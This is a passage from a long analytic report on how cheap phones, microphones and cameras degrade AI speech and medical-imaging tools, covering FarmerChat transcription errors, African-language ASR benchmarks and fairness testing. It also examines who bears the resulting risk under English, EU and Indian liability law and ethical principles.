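The conference unit and the USB array stood in about the same place, yet the USB array led to 44% more errors when the audio was cut by hand. But with the first automatic method, the USB array had the lowest error rate of the three. Cutting the audio badly added more errors than using the worse microphone and hid the difference between the devices. A company that tested only its complete product might conclude that the microphone does not matter, then find that it does once the cutting improves.

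The best device also depended on the speaker. For the one English speaker who wore the glasses, the error rate was 15% with the glasses and 39% with the USB array. For the Vietnamese speaker, the USB array did best, at 23%, and the glasses worst, at 26%. With so few people, these figures are weak evidence about English or Vietnamese speakers in general. The speakers also made the reference transcripts by correcting Whisper's output, which may make its error rates look too low. They talked in a quiet room, and none of the devices was a phone. Even so, the experiment rules out the common explanation that devices differ because different people said different things. The results also fit the finding that two USB recorders that looked the same gave very different results.

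### FarmerChat's recordings

Digital Green, a development organisation, runs FarmerChat, an advice service for small-scale farmers. Farmers can type, speak or send a photograph, and the service has answered millions of questions. Many users have limited literacy, so a large share of questions arrive as speech recorded on low-end phones. A tractor or a radio may be running nearby, and a relative or an agricultural adviser often helps with the app and talks over the farmer.

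*Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (Chandrashekar, Singh and Pedapudi, 2026) tested ten recognition systems on 10,934 of these recordings, made between June 2024 and February 2025. For each language, the table gives the lowest word error rate among the ten systems and that system's character error rate, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words.

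| Language | Recordings | High-noise share | Best word error rate | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4,626 | 3.0% | 16.2% | 12.5% |
| Telugu | 4,075 | 11.5% | 33.2% | 16.2% |
| Odia | 2,233 | 13.6% | 35.1% | 15.2% |

High-noise audio was about four times as common in Odia as in Hindi, and the Odia error rate was about twice as high (35.1% versus 16.2%), but noise can explain only a little of that difference. If the quieter Odia recordings had the Hindi error rate, the noisy ones would need a rate of about 155%, or roughly three errors for every two words, to produce the Odia average.

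The way a language forms and writes words probably explains more. One wrong letter makes a whole word wrong, so languages with longer words get higher word error rates from the same number of wrong letters. The gap between Hindi and Odia shrinks from 19 percentage points to less than 3 when errors are counted by letter instead of by word. Basu and colleagues' results for five other Indian languages or language sets fit this only in part, because error rates fell as average word length went from short to medium and rose only for longer words. Training matters as well. Google's recogniser had the best result in Hindi but an error rate of 70.7% in Odia, and Whisper's rate in Odia was 125.6% because it added so many words nobody had said.

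### When "fertilizer" becomes "food"

*Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain* (Singh, Pedapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports 194 cases in Digital Green's recordings where a recogniser wrote *khadya* (Hindi for "food") instead of *khad* ("fertilizer"). It also reports 335 cases of "medicine" (which can mean a pesticide) transcribed as "claim", 153 of "seed" as "in-between", and 88 of "transplant" as "stop".

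Suppose a farmer asks, "How much fertilizer should I give my wheat?" A transcript that replaces "fertilizer" with "food" and one that omits "my" both have a word error rate of 12.5%, but only the first changes the question.

Digital Green therefore also uses a weighted error rate, which divides the total weight of the wrong words by the weight of all the words in the reference. Words for crops, pests and farming practices have a weight of 4, and ordinary words 1. If "fertilizer" and "wheat" both have a weight of 4, the eight words have a total weight of 14. The "food" error then counts as 4/14, or 29%, and the missing "my" as 1/14, or 7%.

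The weighting changes which system ranks first. In Hindi, Google's recogniser had the lowest word error rate, 16.2%, but only the fifth-lowest weighted rate, 24.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also from Google, had a word error rate of 18.5% and the lowest weighted rate, 13.3%. A buyer who compared only word error rates would have chosen Google's recogniser, which made more of its mistakes on the words farmers most need it to get right.

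Errors can also be bunched together. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) notes that, in a dictation of eleven sentences of similar length, a 9% error rate could mean one wrong word in every eleven or one whole sentence missing. In its tests, the dictation tools Zoom and GPT-Live had almost the same error rate on English spoken in a quiet room, 7.4% and 7.3%. When people whispered, Zoom left out 28% of the words and GPT-Live 1%. A reader may notice a garbled word, but the text doesn't show where a sentence is missing.

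Singh and colleagues measured the harm more directly by comparing one cloud recogniser's transcripts of farmers' questions with human transcripts. A language model judged whether the recogniser had preserved the farmer's point. The point was lost in 6% of low-noise clips, 7% of medium-noise clips and 10% of high-noise clips, and partly lost in another 11% or 12% of each group. These figures are rough because people did not check the model's judgements. Most clips have little noise, so most of the lost questions probably come from recordings that sound fine.

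FarmerChat has no step that catches these failures. The recognisers' suppliers may reject a clip that is too short or too noisy, but any transcript they return goes straight to the language model that writes the advice, as if the farmer had typed it. That model answers fluently even if the farmer asked a different question. The fluent answer makes the error harder to notice, and a farmer who has trouble reading cannot easily check the transcript. The farmer will probably notice if the answer is about food, but an answer about the wrong pesticide or dose is much harder to spot.

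### What the extra processing gained

Singh and colleagues then added processing steps around the recognisers without retraining them. The first step cleans noisy audio. The next identifies who is speaking when and keeps only the speech of the person who seems to be the farmer. This is normally the loudest speaker, on the assumption that the farmer is holding the phone. After recognition, another step corrects garbled farming words using a list of about 18,000 terms. The table shows word error rates before and after these steps for 2,673 clips in Hindi, Telugu and Odia, and for the 522 of those clips with more than one speaker.

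| Recogniser | All clips, before | All clips, after | Several speakers, before | Several speakers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 43.9% | 33.9% | 82.5% | 48.0% |
| Sarvam saaras:v3 | 39.9% | 32.2% | 71.3% | 46.4% |
| Azure Speech | 43.9% | 36.9% | 68.6% | 46.5% |
| IndicConformer 600M | 36.5% | 34.7% | 50.8% | 42.9% |

Error rates fell by 16% to 23% for the three cloud systems and by 5% for IndicConformer, a model that can run without a cloud service. Almost all the gain came from keeping only the farmer's voice. The reference transcripts contain only the farmer's words, so every bystander's word that a system transcribes counts as an error, and removing bystanders' speech removes those errors. Singh and colleagues estimate that this step costs about two US cents per hour of audio.

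When the farmer is the only speaker, speaker selection can cut off their first words if the software marks the start of speech too late. In a pilot with 90 single-speaker clips, the word error rate improved, but a measure of how well the farmer's own words were preserved fell from 0.712 to 0.667. The researchers recommend using selection only when the software detects another speaker who talks for at least one second.

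Cleaning was unreliable, as in the experiments by Basu and colleagues. On high-noise clips it lowered Gemini's error rate by 14.7 percentage points but raised Sarvam's by 6.1 and Azure's by 3.4. Even for Gemini, it improved results on 28 clips, worsened them on 20 and left 46 unchanged. A programme that changes its recogniser would have to test the cleaning step again.

The correction step edits only words that farmers almost never use. It can repair a non-word such as *kharpatva* to *kharpatvar* (weed), but it leaves *khadya* (food) alone, because that is a real word and only the rest of the sentence can show that the farmer meant "fertilizer". The steps that Singh and colleagues measured therefore do not fix the fertilizer error. Across the four recognisers, the correction step changed 194 transcripts, improving the word error rate in 37 and worsening it in 17.

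They have built a quality gate that might catch it, but have not measured its effect. The gate would flag transcripts with doubtful farming words, and the model that writes the advice could then hedge or ask the farmer to confirm the word. This seems more promising than cleaning the audio, because the farmer knows what the question was. The system would have to ask aloud for people who cannot read well, and too many questions might drive users away. Better transcripts may not be enough. In a small pilot on noisy clips, a judge that did not know which transcripts had gone through the extra steps showed no preference for the answers based on them.

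IndicConformer had the lowest error rate before any processing, which makes it attractive where the connection is poor. But it garbled more farming terms than the cloud systems. It also has 600 million parameters, which would take up about 600 megabytes at one byte each, a lot for a low-end phone. Singh and colleagues did not report tests on farmers' own handsets or compare phone models.

### Unscripted speech in African languages

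*AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, May 2026) tests speech models on unscripted speech from podcasts, interviews and conversations in 20 African languages. The table compares average word error rates across 14 of these languages with those from an earlier version of the benchmark, which consisted mostly of read speech.

| Model | Mostly read speech | Unscripted speech |
|---|---|---|
| Sahara-v2 (Intron) | 20.55% | 23.78% |
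| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 36.80% | 32.13% |
| Omnilingual CTC 7B | 27.16% | 32.20% |
| Omnilingual CTC 1B | 33.10% | 33.91% |
| Omnilingual CTC 300M | 42.52% | 39.20% |

Even the best model gets about one word in four wrong. Google has since released newer versions of Gemini, including the one that Singh and colleagues tested. The largest Omnilingual model, with 7 billion parameters, makes about a fifth fewer errors on unscripted speech than the smallest, with 300 million. A cheap phone without a connection can run only a small model, so it can reduce accuracy even with a perfect microphone.

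Unscripted speech was not always harder to recognize. Sahara-v2's error rate in Swahili was 14.2% on the older recordings and 7.1% on the unscripted ones, while in Luganda it rose from 19.4% to 39.3%. Awobade and colleagues suggest that some models may have been trained on speech similar to the new test recordings. Error rates also varied widely by language. The best model for Kinyarwanda made errors on 6.6% of words, and the best for Fulani on 35.2%.

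Awobade and colleagues work at Intron, which makes Sahara-v2. They also cleaned the two largest sets of recordings by listening to the samples on which their best-performing model did unusually badly and removing those with bad audio or a mismatched transcript. This removed about 10% of samples. Removing mismatched transcripts is sensible, but removing bad audio has the same effect as leaving ungradable photographs out of a retinal study. The procedure may also favour the model used for the check, because bad samples that only its rivals got wrong would have stayed in.

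The figures for particular subjects need similar caution. On sentences labelled as agriculture, Sahara-v2 had an error rate of 16.1% and Gemini 3 Flash 36.7%. But another AI model had assigned the labels, and when people checked a sample, only 42% were right. On sentences containing numbers, Sahara-v2's error rate was 20.3%. That rate covers every word, so it does not show how often the model got the number itself wrong, which is what matters for a dose or a payment.

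The benchmark is good evidence that current models struggle with everyday speech in many African languages, but weak evidence about cheap phones, because it does not break down results by device and a podcast guest may have had an excellent microphone.

### Telling the phone apart from the speaker

People with less money tend to have cheaper phones, and they may also have a different accent or speak a language with little training data. In *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) call one result "channel bias". If recordings of marginalised groups come disproportionately from poor equipment or echoing rooms, a model may learn to treat the sound of the equipment as a sign of who is speaking.

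The same pattern can distort comparisons of how well a system serves different groups. Suppose a recogniser has the following word error rates for speakers with two accents.

| | Good phone | Cheap phone |
|---|---|---|
| Accent A | 10% | 16% |
| Accent B | 14% | 20% |

Accent B adds 4 points to the error rate and a cheap phone adds 6. If 80% of speakers with accent A have a good phone, but only 20% of those with accent B do, the average error rates are 11.2% and 18.8%. A researcher who did not know about the phones would report an accent gap of 7.6 points, almost twice its real size. The developer might then spend its budget on recordings of accent B, which would not reduce the errors caused by cheap phones.

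The bias can also run the other way. If speakers with accent B had the better phones, the phones would hide part of the accent gap. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) adjusted for how loud each voice was relative to the noise in Fair-Speech, a collection designed for comparing groups of speakers. Differences between ethnic groups remained in all 34 combinations of model and numerical precision, and the gap was 15% larger on average after the adjustment. Noise therefore did not explain the gap, but the adjustment does not cover echo or distortion, which a cheap microphone can also add.

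Equipment can also affect one group more than another. *On the Language and Gender Biases in PSTN, VoIP and Neural Audio* (2025) found that codecs reduced an automatic measure of sound quality more for women's voices than for men's. The difference was largest for traditional telephone codecs, where at least three quarters of the men's recordings scored higher than three quarters of the women's. The study found no such bias by age, dialect region, race or education. It did not measure transcription errors, but it shows why a test on good microphones could miss a gap that appears on phone calls.

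Paired recording can separate these effects. Testers place the phones side by side at the same distance from the speaker and record each person on all of them at once. The words, voice and background noise are then the same, so any difference in errors comes from the phone. If the testers do this with speakers of both accents, they can fill in all four cells of the table above. To compare networks, they can send the same recording through each one.

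Existing collections only partly follow this design. *LOTUSDIS* (2025), a collection of Thai meetings, recorded with nine microphones of six types at once, but some sit about 12 cm from the speaker's mouth and one is 10 metres away, so the device and the distance change together. For *SW-ASR* (2026), speakers recorded the same 30 words through WhatsApp, mobile calls, WeChat and Facebook. If they repeated the words for each recording, part of any difference would come from how they spoke. Lin and colleagues report that systematic tests across device types "remain largely absent".

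Pairing also greatly reduces the number of speakers a test needs. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how many speakers are needed in each of two separate groups, *n* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)²σ²/δ². Here δ is the gap the testers want to detect, σ is the standard deviation of error rates between speakers, and *z*₁ and *z*₂ depend on how much risk of a wrong conclusion the testers accept. In the paper's example, σ is 15 percentage points and δ is 10, which gives about 35 speakers per group. With the same σ, detecting a 3-point gap between two phones would take a separate group of about 390 people for each phone.

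If each person uses both phones, the only variation that matters is in the difference between each person's two error rates, and the factor of 2 drops out. If that difference has a standard deviation of 5 points, about 22 people are enough to detect the 3-point gap. Testers should average the errors for each speaker first, as Herron and colleagues recommend, because 100 sentences from one person are not 100 independent results.

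To test whether a model handles an accent badly, a researcher should compare speakers on the same phone. Income needs different treatment. Herron and colleagues note that people of low socioeconomic status in Fair-Speech are more likely to face background noise or old equipment. Because low income leads to worse transcripts partly through cheap phones, adjusting for the phone when comparing rich and poor users hides part of the harm. A study should report the gap between these users on their own phones as well as the gap that remains when everyone uses the same phone.

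## What it means to bear the risk

Cheap equipment makes errors more likely, but the person an error harms is seldom the one who chose the equipment. "Bearing the risk" can mean four things. One is suffering the harm, as when a patient goes blind or a farmer loses a crop. Another is paying for it, through bus fares, lost wages, hospital treatment or compensation. A third is being legally answerable, so that a court could order that party to compensate the injured person. The last is being able to prevent the harm, for example by buying a better lens, changing a threshold or asking a caller to repeat a word.

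Bearing the risk can mean suffering the harm, being legally liable or paying compensation, and these can fall on different parties. Suppose a hospital in England carelessly misses a cancer. The patient becomes ill and the hospital is legally liable, but the compensation comes from a scheme that hospitals pay into. The company that made the software may lose nothing, even if it was best placed to prevent the error.

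### Three cases

In the first case, a retinal tool rejects a blurred photograph, and the nurse sends the patient, who has sight-threatening disease, to a specialist in another town. In the second, a clinic photographs a melanoma with a phone that is not on the developer's approved list, and the tool clears it. In the third, a voice service mishears a farmer, who then sprays the wrong pesticide. The table shows who bears each kind of risk. The legal entries assume the negligence law that England and India broadly share.

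| Case and kind of risk | Patient or farmer | Health worker or farm adviser | Deployer | Developer | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused photograph: harm | Loses sight if nobody follows up | None | None | None | None |
| Refused photograph: cost | Fare and a day's wages | Time spent on retakes | Specialist appointments | None | Screenings that give no result |
| Refused photograph: legal | Must show that someone was careless | Low | Moderate if it arranged no follow-up | Low | Very low |
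| Refused photograph: prevention | Can attend follow-up | Can retake the photograph | Can have specialists read refused photographs | Can change the quality cut-off | Can pay for a better camera or for transport |
| Missed melanoma: harm | Serious illness or death | Distress | None | None | None |
| Missed melanoma: cost | Lost income | Usually none, as the employer pays | Treatment and compensation | Whatever its contract or a court requires | Higher treatment bills if it is a health ministry |
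| Missed melanoma: legal | Must prove the cause | Moderate | High | Low in England, higher under new EU rules | Very low |
| Missed melanoma: prevention | Can seek a second opinion | Can check the approved list | Can buy a listed phone | Can make the software reject unlisted phones | Can pay for listed phones |
| Wrong farming answer: harm | Lost crop, or poisoning | None | None | None | None |
| Wrong farming answer: cost | Almost all of it | None | None | None | None |
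| Wrong farming answer: legal | Has few ways to claim | Low | Uncertain | Low | Very low |
| Wrong farming answer: prevention | Can repeat the question | Can check the answer | Can ask the farmer to confirm key words | Can improve recognition of farming words | Can pay for tests on farmers' phones |

The patient or farmer suffers the physical harm in all three cases and is least able to prevent it. A patient can ask for a second opinion, but has no reason to unless they know the clinic's phone is an unlisted model.

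The developer sets the quality cut-off and the funder's budget often determines the camera, yet neither pays when a patient has to travel. Funders are also rarely legally liable, because courts seldom treat a donation alone as making the donor responsible for a patient's care.

The cost rows probably understate the burden on patients. When a clinic with a fixed budget has to treat an advanced cancer, it has less to spend on later patients, so they bear part of the cost. A farmer has nobody to share a loss with. India's public crop insurance covers losses that farmers cannot prevent, such as those from drought and flood, so it is unlikely to pay for a crop that the wrong pesticide killed.

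### How contracts and labels move responsibility

A developer's list of approved devices shows clinics which ones will work, but it also affects who is blamed if something goes wrong. A clinic that cannot afford a listed phone uses the one it has. If the tool misses a melanoma, the developer can argue that the clinic ignored the instructions, and the patient's lawyer will ask the clinic why it did so. The list leaves the patient in at least as much danger but shifts much of the legal responsibility to the clinic.

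The instructions for DERM, the British skin-cancer tool, make the organisation that buys it responsible for the wording of automatic letters to patients and for deciding what to do when the output may be wrong. They open with a notice that Skin Analytics "cannot accept any financial or other responsibilities" resulting from the use of its software and gives no warranties. The detailed terms are in the company's contract with each organisation.

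Such a notice has limited legal force. Under the UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business cannot use a contract or notice to escape liability for death or injury that its own negligence causes. It can generally exclude liability for other losses, such as a clinic's lost income, only if the exclusion is reasonable. The EU's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), bars contract terms that limit a manufacturer's liability to the injured person.

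The notice can affect how the developer and the clinic divide the cost of a claim. English courts let two businesses agree which of them will pay in the end, as long as the patient can still claim. NHS Resolution handles negligence claims against the National Health Service (NHS) in England. Its *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* advises hospitals to require manufacturers to hold enough indemnity cover and to agree a clear way of recovering money from them. A hospital that agrees to carry the risk itself may face extra liability. A large hospital group can probably negotiate these protections, but a rural clinic may have to accept whatever contract it is offered.

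The notice and the device list are also evidence that the developer warned the clinic. But Skin Analytics must approve each clinic's procedures before launch, which makes it harder for the company to argue that it did not know how a clinic would use the tool.

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises the UK government, published its *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* on 10 September 2026. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission wants more balanced contracts that record the risk controls and regulatory commitments of both the manufacturer and the healthcare provider, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". The commission also wants patients to have access to compensation when care falls short.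 A government response is to follow.

### Price's case against relying on labels

The law professor Nicholson Price thinks that labels cannot solve the problem of contextual bias, the errors that arise when developers train medical AI in well-resourced hospitals and others use it in places with fewer resources. This bias can arise even if the original hospital treats all its patients well, because it comes from the difference between the two places.

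Price gives the example of Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer centre in New York. It may be right to give a patient there a powerful mix of drugs with potentially fatal side effects, because specialist nurses can step in if something goes wrong. A model trained on that centre's records would recommend the same drugs at a community hospital without those nurses. A cheap camera creates a similar mismatch earlier, when the model receives the image.

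Price doubts that having doctors check the AI's recommendations is enough, because doctors may not know enough to spot its mistakes, may come to rely on it, and are absent from many of the places that need it most. He also expects labels describing where and how the developer trained the tool to be hard to write and easy to ignore. If clinics did follow them, the places with the least expertise would have to do without the tool, which would defeat much of its purpose. He favors public investment in collecting health data from more kinds of places, and rules that make developers show that a tool works across them.

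A clinic that owns only Samsung phones cannot use DERM's dermoscopic mode if it follows the current list of approved phones. If it ignores the list, its patients get a tool that the developer does not support on that phone, and the clinic is likely to be blamed for any error.

The argument is weaker where a health service can afford the listed equipment. Fewer than 2% of the lesions that clinics sent to DERM in 2025 went without a result, so a strict list can work in practice. Price acknowledged in 2019 that he could not yet point to a case where contextual bias had done harm. Since then, the tests on handheld ultrasound and close-up skin photographs have shown that accuracy falls when the equipment changes, but they measured errors, not injuries.

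### Negligence and the problem of proof

An injured patient's usual claim is for negligence. The patient has to show that the clinic or clinician owed a duty of care, that the care fell below the expected standard, and that this caused the harm. English courts generally accept a practice that a responsible body of doctors supports, provided the reasoning is logical.

NHS Resolution considers claims far more likely against the hospital than against the developer. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on AI and liability that does not bind the courts. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the taskforce thinks a hospital cannot hand over its duty to treat patients safely to anyone else. So if an AI tool causes harm that the hospital had a duty to prevent, the hospital is likely to be liable even if its decision to use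 AI was reasonable.

Off-label use means using a product outside the conditions its maker has approved. It is not automatically negligent, and doctors often prescribe medicines this way. But NHS Resolution expects disputes to depend partly on whether staff used the AI in line with guidance, training and regulatory approval, and whether they disregarded its known limitations. A clinic that had photographed the same lesions with its own phone and one the maker lists, and found no difference, would have a much better defence than one that had never checked.

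Even if the clinic was careless, the patient may be unable to prove that the equipment caused the missed diagnosis. In Skin Analytics' comparison of two lenses, DERM missed 2.5 of every 100 cancers with the better lens and 6.6 with the worse one. If every cancer missed with the better lens would also be missed with the worse one, the better lens would have caught 4.1 of those 6.6 cancers, or 62%. An English court asks whether the equipment more likely than not caused the missed diagnosis, so a patient whose cancer was missed with the worse lens could win on these figures if the court accepted statistics as proof.

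If sensitivity is *s*₁ with good equipment and *s*₂ with cheap equipment, the cheap equipment causes a share (*s*₁ − *s*₂)/(1 − *s*₂) of the misses. That share is above one half only if the cheap equipment more than doubles the number of misses. If sensitivity falls from 95% to 91%, for example, the number of cancers missed out of 100 rises from five to nine, and the cheap equipment causes four of the nine. Each of the nine patients has a 44% chance of being one of those four, so on statistics alone all nine would lose their claims.

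The patient must also show that an earlier diagnosis would probably have led to a better outcome. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's mistake delayed a man's cancer treatment and cut his chance of being disease-free after ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim because he would probably not have been cured anyway.

English law sometimes relaxes this test. The taskforce sees no reason why courts could not find a defendant liable for AI harm to which it "materially contributed", if several parties' failures combined to cause a single injury. It is less clear whether this would help a patient whose cancer a single tool either found or missed.

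### Product liability in Britain and the EU

Product liability law makes the maker of a defective product strictly liable, so a patient may not have to prove that anybody was careless. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that in the UK, strict liability is probably relevant only where AI is built into a physical product. DERM is an online service, so it would probably fall outside. Without fault or a contract, the loss typically stays with the person who suffered it. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, warns in New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI* that clinicians could end up with all the legal responsibility for a defective AI system.

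The EU's new directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The manufacturer is liable for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and loss of private data. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer and authorised representative are liable too. DERM's instructions name a company in Malta as its importer, so an EU patient could sue a company inside the EU over any version the directive covers.

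A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. The court has to consider both the instructions and any reasonably foreseeable use, and these are likely to be the main dispute if a clinic uses an unlisted phone. The developer will point to its list of phones and its warnings. The patient can reply that the developer knew clinics own many kinds of phone and could have made the software check whether a phone was listed. Courts have not yet ruled on this under the new rules, and the answer may depend on how clear the warning was and how easy the check would have been to build.

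If the court finds a defect, the clinic's mistake does not reduce what the developer owes the patient. The developer may try to recover some of the money from the clinic under national law. The label therefore still matters between the two companies, but it protects the developer less against the patient's claim than it would in a negligence case.

The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A patient with a plausible case can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its accuracy figures for each phone. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product is defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it, and the developer has to rebut the presumption.

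A clinic that retrains a model on images from its own cheap probe could take on the developer's liability, because anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. The clinic would be safer asking the developer to make the change.

The directive would give a farmer less protection. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the directive covers harm to people but not lost money. A farmer poisoned by the wrong pesticide could claim for the injury, but not for a crop grown only for sale, which counts as property used for work. It is less clear whether a family that eats part of its harvest could claim for a lost crop. The directive's preamble also excludes information as such from the definition of a product, so a developer could argue that a wrong answer is only information.

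Each EU country has to write the directive into its own law, and many are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from about four months before the deadline, shows that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and that twelve countries had drafts. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). A directive does not by itself create duties for private companies, so patients in late countries will generally have to rely on the old rules for now.

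The directive does not cover a clinic's own carelessness. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it. Members of the European Parliament now disagree about whether to revive such rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

### The position in India

India is home to both the Aravind retinal screening programme and many of the farmers who use voice advice. Its Consumer Protection Act 2019 lets people claim for harm from defective products and poor services without going through the ordinary civil courts. The Act defines a product as an article, goods, a substance or a raw material and does not mention software, so it is unclear whether it covers a program that runs on a distant server. A company that puts its own mark on someone else's product counts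 as its manufacturer, so the Indian companies that license Google's retinal model could be liable for it.

Labels may protect companies more in India than in the EU. The Indian Act bars a product liability claim against the seller if someone had misused, altered or modified the product at the time of the harm. A developer could argue that using a camera not listed on the label is misuse. If only experts may use a product, a manufacturer that took reasonable steps to warn them also has a defence against a patient's claim of inadequate warnings, even if the patient never saw the warning.

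The Act also excludes free services. In 1995 India's Supreme Court held that if a hospital charges some of its patients, those it treats free can also claim under consumer law, but a service that is free to everyone is not covered. A farmer who uses a free advice line may therefore have no consumer claim. The Act excludes commercial and economic loss too, which would make it hard to claim for a poor harvest after the wrong dose of fertilizer. The farmer could still sue for negligence in a civil court, but would need a record of the call, expert evidence about the crop, and money for a lawyer.

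### Claims so far

No lawsuit over a retinal or skin-image AI tool was publicly known as of early December 2026. NHS Resolution describes AI as "relatively novel from a claims perspective" and asks hospitals to report possible claims early.

The nearest lawsuits concern other kinds of tool, and none is about the quality of a camera or microphone. Two people who had strokes after operations have sued in Texas, alleging that AI in TruDi, a surgical navigation system, contributed to their injuries. Reuters could not verify the allegations (*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*). Acclarent, one of the companies involved, denies them and argues that it only distributed the device, according to MedBound Times. In July 2026 a Florida man sued OpenAI over medical advice from ChatGPT that, he alleges, nearly killed him (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed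 a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, 2026).

The lack of claims is weak evidence that cheap equipment does no harm. If a tool wrongly clears a patient, they may learn of the cancer a year later and never find out which phone took the picture. Someone who goes blind after a tool refuses their photograph may blame themselves for missing the appointment.

### Should those who benefit pay?

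Many people think that whoever gains from an activity should, in fairness, pay for the damage it does. French lawyers call this principle *risque-profit*, and it has influenced the law on employers' liability. In the melanoma case, it implies that the developer and the health service should both pay, because the developer earns a fee and the health service saves specialists' time. The table shows that the health service already pays much of the cost, while the developer pays only what a contract or court order requires.

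The principle works best for the decision to buy cheap equipment. At the prices Tang found, a clinic in São Paulo saves about R$60,000 by buying a refurbished Nikon camera instead of a refurbished Canon. The clinic could set aside part of that saving to follow up patients whose photographs are inadequate.

The objection is that patients and farmers are often the main beneficiaries. A charity that runs a free advice line makes no profit and the farmers get most of the value, so the principle would leave a farmer to bear the loss of a crop. The R$60,000 may not be a real saving either, if the clinic could never have afforded the Canon and would otherwise have offered no screening. A better version of the principle would share the losses among everyone who benefits, through a small levy on each screening or a fund that the donor pays into, so that they do not fall only on the few people the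 tool fails.

### Should the cheapest preventer be responsible?

Guido Calabresi, an American judge and legal scholar, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the total cost of accidents and of preventing them. The law should therefore place responsibility on the party that can avoid the accident most cheaply.

Suppose a skin tool is less accurate with unlisted phones. Phones usually record their model in the image file, so the developer could spend $20,000 to make its software reject files from unlisted models. Alternatively, the 200 clinics using the tool could each buy a listed phone and lens for $1,500, a total of $300,000, or 750 patients whom the tool had cleared could each pay $40 for a second opinion, a total of $30,000. The developer is the cheapest preventer. If only ten clinics used the tool, they could buy the phones and lenses for $15,000,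 which is less than the cost of the developer's check.

In the farming case, the deployer can probably prevent the harm most cheaply, by having the service ask "Did you mean fertilizer?" before it answers. Assigning the risk to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply gives that party a reason to act. That party is almost never the patient or the farmer, who now suffer nearly all the harm.

The party that can prevent the harm most cheaply may still be unable to afford the fix. A rural clinic might be able to prevent the harm for $1,500, less than anyone else would spend, but not have the money. Making the clinic liable would then close the service without protecting anyone. The software check has a similar drawback, because a clinic with only unlisted phones would lose the tool. Calabresi treated justice as a separate requirement that can rule out the cheapest arrangement. When the cheapest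 preventer is poor, somebody else has to provide the money, and the funder is the obvious candidate.

### Should anyone face a risk without a benefit or a say?

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others. Others may override that right only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. He and Hélène Hermansson later proposed checking who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it and who decides on it, and paying most attention to cases where these are different people.

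Google's retinal tool in Thailand failed this test at first. Under the original rules, patients whose photographs the tool rejected had to travel, while the others got results almost at once. The rejected patients had no say in the cut-off. Much of that unfairness went away once specialists reviewed the rejected photographs before patients had to travel, without any change to the camera or the model.

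The test is harder to apply to the melanoma case. The clinic's patients benefit, because most of them get a quick and correct answer. But they have no say in the choice of phone unless someone tells them about it, and a patient with no other clinic nearby can hardly refuse. Similarly, a farmer chooses to call the advice line but does not know that it can mistake one pesticide for another.

Hansson asks whether the whole system is fair instead of giving each person at risk a right to refuse, which would let one patient block a programme that helps thousands. But someone has to judge whether the system is fair, and that is usually the deployer or the funder, who gain from a favourable answer. The principle also does not settle who should compensate an injured patient. It is more useful for deciding how to run a programme. Patients who had to travel because the system rejected their photograph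 could help set the rules for follow-up, and farmers could help decide which words the service must confirm before it gives advice.

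## Whether a weaker tool is better than none

A clinic that runs an AI tool on equipment the developer never tested can argue that its patients would otherwise get nothing. If that is true, the question of who bears the risk is much less worrying, because most people would accept a risk that leaves them better off.

### The case for deploying first

Wayan Vota, who co-founded ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, argues that withholding AI from health systems in poorer countries will soon be as hard to defend as withholding any other life-saving treatment. In many of these places, he writes in *When Does NOT Using AI in LMIC Healthcare Become Unethical?* (2025), the choice is between "AI-assisted care and no care at all".

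Large funders and companies share much of his outlook. Bill Gates has said AI can be a "gamechanger" in countries short of health workers, according to Reuters' *Gates and OpenAI team up for AI health push in African countries* (2026). The Gates Foundation and OpenAI have committed $50 million to a programme for 1,000 African clinics. Microsoft and the Novartis Foundation have argued that AI could let poorer countries "leapfrog" richer ones (McCoy et al., 2025).

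The strongest argument for using a weaker tool has four premises. The clinic has no specialist, so the tool replaces nobody. Even on poor equipment, the tool does better than the care people get now. People die when deployment is delayed. And requiring local evidence first keeps the tool out of the clinics least able to produce that evidence.

Vota wants regulators to fast-track tools "proven effective in similar contexts", not to drop testing. Deciding what counts as similar is difficult. Even when two clinics have the same diseases and the same staff shortage, a different lens or probe can change what the tool gets right.

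### No specialist, and nothing better

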